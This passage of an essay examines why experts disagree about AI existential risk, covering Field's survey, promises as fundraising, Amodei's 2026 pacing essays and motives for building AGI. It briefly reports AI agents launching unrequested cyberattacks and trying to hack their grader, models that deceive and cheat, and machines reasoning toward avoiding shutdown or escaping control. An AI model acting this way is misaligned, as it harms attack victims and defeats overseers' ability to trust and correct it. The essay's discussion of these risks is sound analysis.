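Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such answers. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9%, or about ten people, worked on AI safety. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

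| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

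The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think it would have no goals of its own, that someone could always switch it off and that talk of catastrophe was exaggerated. Others saw it as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself, and they took catastrophe more seriously. The safety researchers, who were the most worried about the technology, were also the most confident that existing methods could produce AGI.

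Field also asked when people should build AGI, with answers ranging from never to as fast as possible. People who wanted it sooner tended to take the danger less seriously, and this was one of the strongest links in the data. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the statement about turning AIs off, compared with 1.8 for those who thought it should never be built.

This is the pattern wishful thinking would produce, since people who want AGI have a reason to play down its dangers. But someone who believes for good reasons that AI is easy to switch off should also be happier to build it soon. The survey measured both beliefs at the same time, so it can't show which came first. It had no question about whether people hoped for cures, wealth or a longer life. Such a question might not have helped much, because people don't always know their motives and may prefer to name the noble ones.

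Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the research on AI safety. Only 21% of respondents had a fair or good knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a machine reason to avoid being switched off. People who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. It may also be that people read about safety because they are already worried. Participants' views barely changed after Field gave them a short text about AI that included warnings by well-known authors.

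Field's sample was small, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship where Field did the study. Researchers' views may also have changed since. In the study, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, but AI has since solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

### How promises raise money

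A hope can affect an industry even if few of its researchers share it. Scholars in the sociology of expectations study the effects of promises about a technology before anyone knows whether they are true. Harro van Lente, a Dutch researcher, described in the 1990s how a promise turns into a requirement. Scientists promise a result, and a funder pays for the work. Rivals start similar projects because they fear missing out. The scientists, who now have staff and deadlines, must deliver what they had only said was possible.

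Moore's law is the usual example of a promise that helped to make itself true. Chip companies expected their competitors to keep to its schedule, so they invested enough to keep to it themselves. But the US government spent a billion dollars in the 1980s on a programme of general advances in AI and failed to reach its goals, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Promising AGI can help a company to buy more chips and hire better engineers, which makes AGI more likely, but it has much less effect on whether ageing cells can safely become young again.

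Geraci argues that popular books promising digital immortality have helped robotics and AI win public and private funding. DeepMind's founders met an early investor through a conference on the singularity, which supports his case. It is harder to say how much of the later money was motivated by such hopes, because companies can buy AI for purely practical reasons, such as answering customers' emails.

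The AI Now Institute says AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". It gives the example of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about AI's energy use by saying that people are not organised to solve climate change and that AI has a better chance of solving it. Anyone who accepts this argument can use a future benefit to justify almost any harm or expense today. The argument also makes political work, such as getting countries to agree on emissions, look less necessary.

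The institute adds that warnings of extinction also help companies by making the product sound immensely powerful. This may be true of some warnings, but Yudkowsky's proposals would shut down the companies' main business. Teslo insists that the beliefs she encountered are sincere and not "marketing hype", though sincere beliefs can also attract investors. The Riemann proof has since shown that the institute's case was weaker where it relied on scholars who said that AI could only remix what people had already made.

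A company's promises also constrain its later decisions. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors that its products could address a market worth $30 trillion. A company that has sold shares on that basis will find it harder to decide that its next model is too dangerous to build.

### Amodei in 2026

Amodei is the clearest example of someone who holds both the hopes and the fears. "The Adolescence of Technology", which he published in January 2026 as a companion to "Machines of Loving Grace", describes how AI might escape control, help terrorists, entrench dictators or destroy jobs. It also warns of a "trap", which Quartz identifies as the trillions of dollars at stake. With so much money to be made, people find it hard to restrain the technology. Amodei nevertheless wrote that stopping AI, or even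 slowing it substantially, was untenable.

Häggström accused Amodei of motivated reasoning, which means arguing towards a conclusion one already wants. He thought glory and ambition probably drove Amodei more than money did, and that the essay's rousing last paragraph showed Amodei imagining himself as a superhero leading humanity to a glorious future. He also complained that Amodei answered a central argument that AI is dangerous by appealing to his experience of building it, without explaining what that experience had taught him. This complaint is stronger because readers can check it against the essay, whereas they can only guess at Amodei's motives.

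In September Amodei changed his position. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) begins with his hopes and with his father, who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. It then argues that companies must improve AI more slowly, for two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

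He doesn't think he was wrong to reject a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom similarly recommends reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before using it fully.

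Amodei still opposes a general pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls one "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI's benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He argues that the odds depend on how carefully people build AI, and so rejects comparing it to a throw of the dice. He proposes laws requiring risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

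These essays count against the simplest version of Häggström's charge, because a man determined to go at full speed would be unlikely to ask for limits, but they don't rule out self-interest. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down, and a limit on all companies tends to protect the leader. Amodei himself writes that coordination would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". It would be better evidence of sincerity if a company slowed down while its rivals did not. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead. He has also let outside evaluators into the company without waiting for others to do the same.

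Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Motivated reasoning matters most here, because the people making that judgement have the most to lose from it. Evaluators who own no shares in the company can correct for this if they have enough access and can publish what they find.

Some critics doubt Dario Amodei's account of where he wants AI to lead. In late November, he denied that he or Anthropic supports handing control of humanity's future to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's earlier writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements suggest otherwise.

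Some employees of AI companies share executives' concern about speed. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Many of them presumably own shares that would lose value if development slowed. But signing required little sacrifice, since the letter asked for the means to slow down later and nobody had to resign.

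### Why people build AGI

Hope explains some careers well. Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010, when there were easier ways to get rich and many researchers found talk of AGI embarrassing. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told *Wired* in 2016 that he had joined despite offers elsewhere of two or three times his market value. Hope is a weaker explanation for people who joined the field after AI companies began paying some of the highest salaries in the world.

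Curiosity can outweigh fear even when someone has little hope. In 2015 a *New Yorker* journalist asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, why he continued his research if he expected governments to use it to terrorise people. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He left Google in 2023 to warn about AI's dangers.

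Yudkowsky writes in his memoir that among people trying to build AGI in the early 2000s, saying "I'm ready to write code" earned respect, while people who admitted they didn't know how to build it safely lost respect. He thinks this desire for status mattered more to him than eagerness for the singularity. He also noticed that his fellow researchers could vividly imagine a rival beating them, but a mistake that killed everyone didn't seem real to them.

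The fear that someone worse will build AGI first is the best-documented motive. In a May 2015 email later made public in a lawsuit, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI that December. Five years later, Amodei and others left OpenAI over disagreements about its direction and started Anthropic. Musk also came to distrust OpenAI, and he founded xAI in 2023. Each founder could reasonably think the race would continue without him, but each new company gave the others another rival to fear.

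Most people building AGI probably have several of these motives, and the mixture affects what could slow them down. Someone who builds it mainly from fear of a worse rival could accept a limit that verifiably binds the rival too. A company that builds it for money would also need to expect that ignoring the limit would cost more than it earned. Someone who hopes to save lives would need evidence that a slower approach would save more of them. Curiosity may be the hardest motive to reconcile with a limit, although Amodei's proposal would leave researchers plenty to discover, because they would spend the extra time studying machines unlike any built before.
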